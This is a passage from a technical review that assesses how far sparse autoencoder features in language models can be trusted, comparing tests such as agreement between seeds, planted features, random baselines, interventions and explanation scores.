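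Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that consistency is attainable and that researchers should prioritize it and report it routinely. In their TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on Pythia-160M, matched atoms had an average similarity of 0.80, ignoring sign, whereas random atoms would score roughly 0.15. This average is not the share of atoms that match. It would also be 0.80 if 60% of atoms matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries and a different part of the network, and for each SAE design they picked the settings that gave the most agreement. Still, 83% of their matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so the agreement is substantial.

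Consistency is weakest for rare features. Atoms that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. A monitor for rare, dangerous behaviour would probably depend on the less consistent atoms.

The two groups also disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK above the standard SAE with an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found the L1 SAE more consistent. With about 60 active atoms on GPT-2, 81% of its atoms reappeared in at least 95% of other runs, against 52% for TopK, but it explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). Song and colleagues' standard SAE had many atoms that rarely fired, which lowered its average consistency.

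The TopK figure comes from 96 runs that differed only in their starting weights. About 10% of atoms reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, and about 8% were still this unstable after training on 10 billion tokens. Deleting unstable atoms harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones.

Unstable atoms together span similar subspaces in different runs, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this by planting 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a typical atom in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails there and the plane is easier to recover than the individual atoms.

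SAEs with good benchmark scores do not necessarily learn the same features either. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one TopK variant, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. They also give three examples of matched pairs from a ReLU SAE, and in two of them the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely by chance, so the runs probably started from the same weights. Independent runs might agree less.

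### Two runs with the same wrong feature

Agreement between runs can miss absorption. In the earlier example of French text (f) and French verbs (v), two runs with different seeds could both learn the absorbed version, in which an atom along f + v replaces v and the French atom does not activate on verbs.

| | Run 1 compared with run 2 | Either run compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of French atoms | 1.00 | 1.00 |
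| Similarity of verb atoms | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of tokens where the French atom fires | 100% | 80% |

The runs agree perfectly, yet a monitor built on either French atom would miss one French token in five. More seeds or a better optimiser wouldn't help, because the wrong answer has a lower loss than the right one. The verb atom would even count as recovered at the usual threshold of 0.7.

Certifying a whole dictionary still requires agreement between runs, but an unmatched atom is not necessarily wrong. If the network has more features than the SAE has atoms, two runs could find different true features, and neither would find them all.

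### Planted features

Researchers can measure recovery by generating artificial activations from a known dictionary. Song and colleagues did this to test whether agreement between training runs can serve as a proxy for recovery. With 16 features in 8 dimensions, the atoms of a TopK SAE had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. Agreement and recovery rose together during training. When the SAE had 160 atoms for 80 features, its average similarity to the true atoms was still 0.95, but agreement fell to 0.77 because the choice of atoms varied between runs. With 80 atoms for 800 features, similarity was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60.

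These data contain no parent and child features, so absorption like that in the French example could not occur. The link between agreement and recovery may therefore not hold for hierarchical features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested SAEs on planted features that were all equally common. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active atoms across a batch instead of the number on each token, recovered 3 of 3,200 while explaining about two thirds of the variance. But on Tang and colleagues' benchmark, BatchTopK recovered 84.8% of features, almost the same as TopK.

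One likely reason is how crowded the features are. The compressed sensing condition described earlier suggests a rough measure of crowding, d / (k log(K/k)), where a higher value means less crowding and an easier problem.

| Data | Features (K) | Dimensions (d) | Active (k) | d / (k log(K/k)) | Recovery by TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, equal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 1.0 | 99.9% |
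| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, long tail | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 1.0 | 43% |
| Song and colleagues, smallest test | 16 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.97 average similarity |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | 10 | 17 | 84.9% |
| Pythia SAE, if its sizes are the true ones | 4,096 | 768 | 40 | 4.1 | unknown |

By this measure, the Pythia SAE's problem falls between the benchmarks in difficulty, so BatchTopK's failure at 1.0 doesn't show that it would fail on Pythia. In other ways all the artificial data are easier, because each activation is an exact sparse sum, without the curves, hierarchies and dependence between tokens found in real networks. Success on such data shows that a training method can find features when the sparse model is correct, but it doesn't test whether that model is correct for a given network.

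### Random and frozen baselines

A test score is evidence of recovery only if an SAE that has not learned the features scores worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* checked this by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training the rest. The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 atoms on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One baseline has a frozen decoder, so its atoms are random directions, and another has a frozen encoder. A third has a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which each atom can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

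With 160 active atoms, a fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version, 60% for the version with a frozen encoder and 58% for the version with a frozen decoder. On an automated interpretability test, the soft-frozen version of a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it looks, because a soft-frozen SAE can still learn a good deal about the true directions. A similarity of 0.8 allows an atom to turn by 37 degrees, so an atom that starts perpendicular to a true atom can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The closest of 73,728 random atoms would typically have a similarity of about 0.09. The result does show that interpretability scores barely change when the atoms have large errors.

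Comparing atoms across seeds would probably detect this baseline. Two soft-frozen atoms with different random starts would have a similarity to each other of only about 0.36, even if both turned as far as allowed towards the same true atom.

Another baseline randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can still produce features with plausible explanations. This is possible because a random network's activations still depend on its input text. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and also compared seeds. Explanation scores could still be high, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Agreement between seeds on the trained model therefore reflects something the model learned in training, even if the atoms are not exactly right.

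### Interventions

None of these tests shows that an atom has the effect its label implies. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) examines such effects in a small network that stores 22 features in 8 dimensions. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 atoms and counted a feature as recovered if some atom had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. For each match, Bal presented the feature alone, deleted the atom's weight, and compared the drop in that feature's output with the change in the other features' outputs. In a reverse test, Bal added the atom when the feature was absent.

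With four active atoms, the SAE recovered all 22 features, but for two of them the matched atom never fired when the feature was present. With 13 active atoms, the matched atom never fired for 3 of the 18 recovered features. The abstract's higher figure of 77% comes from an earlier run and counts every feature's nearest atom, even though most of those atoms fell below the 0.90 threshold.

All five failures occurred because the network stored two features in opposite directions and the SAE used one atom for both. Since SAE weights cannot be negative, the atom fires for only one of them, though its similarity to the other is almost exactly −1. A comparison that kept the sign of the similarity would have caught this. Subtracting the atom still accurately steered the feature it doesn't fire for, so an atom that can't be used to monitor a feature can still be useful for steering it.

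Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from eight prompts with the concept and eight without. Only seven concepts had an atom with a similarity of at least 0.5 to the estimated direction, and one of those seven atoms never fired on its concept. This result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to 58%.

Interventions can also succeed with a poor dictionary. In the RAVEL test, researchers encode a word such as "Paris", replace some of its weights with those for "Tokyo", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports scores of 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained SAEs at the higher numbers of active atoms, 0.57 to 0.62 for SAEs with entirely random atoms, and up to 0.78 for soft-frozen SAEs. The choice of which weights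 to replace is learned and can combine many atoms, so a good score doesn't certify any one of them.

An intervention could expose the absorbed French feature, but only if the tester thought to measure French. Deleting the wrong verb atom from a French verb also removes the French direction, which deleting the true verb atom would not do.

### Explanations and human meaning

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a language model reads up to 15 of the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. Another copy of the model then uses the description to predict whether each of 100 test passages activates the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. Half of the test passages activate the feature, so chance is 0.5.

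This score can hide serious errors. For the absorbed French atom, the description "French text" would be right for every token on which the atom fires and for 94% of the others, giving a score of about 0.97. The score also doesn't reflect how rare a feature is, because it uses equal numbers of active and inactive passages. If a description is right for 95% of both groups and the feature fires on one passage in a thousand, then in ordinary text the feature would be silent on 98% of the passages that fit its description.

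A feature can also get a high explanation score without closely matching any feature from a run with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations that scored 0.87, although its counterpart in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. The scores are still somewhat informative, since Gerasimov and colleagues found 4.5 times as many perfect scores among stable features as among unstable ones. But Ghosh and colleagues raised explanation scores in 79% of comparisons by training on unusually varied activations, although this training tended to make reconstruction worse.

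Probing starts from a concept instead of a feature. The tester picks the atom whose average weight differs most between examples with and without the concept, then uses that atom alone to classify new examples. With 225 active atoms, SAEs with random atoms and fully trained SAEs both scored 0.70. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* attributes this to dictionary size, because among tens of thousands of atoms some will correlate with almost any concept.

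A contraction theorem cannot establish what a feature means, because its data include the activations but not the text. If we swap "coffee" and "coffin" throughout a text and also swap their entries in the network's input table, the activations stay the same, and so does the posterior, but a feature that fired on "coffee" now fires on "coffin".

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) use a stricter standard than an explanation score in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. A feature must fire reliably on the concept, and changing the feature must change the concept's role in the output. Using public SAEs for Llama 3.1, they reproduced basic examples of feature extraction and steering, but steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context, and related features were hard to tell apart. They recommend prioritizing reliable prediction and control of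 a model's output over interpreting its internals. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey described a related shift at Anthropic, from trying to explain networks completely towards interpretability work with nearer-term safety uses.

The table compares the tests with the five requirements for a certificate.

| Test | 1. Concerns individual features | 2. Works at realistic sizes | 3. Checks the model's assumptions | 4. Covers the trained SAE | 5. Connects to human meaning |
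|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between seeds | Partly: runs can share an error | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Planted features | Yes, on artificial data | Mostly smaller | No, it builds them in | Only the training method | No |
| Random and frozen baselines | No, they test the scores | Yes | No | Indirectly | No, but they expose weak scores |
| Interventions | Partly: effects, not exact directions | Yes, on few concepts so far | No | Yes | Partly |
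| Explanation scores and probing | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly: when a feature fires, not what it does |
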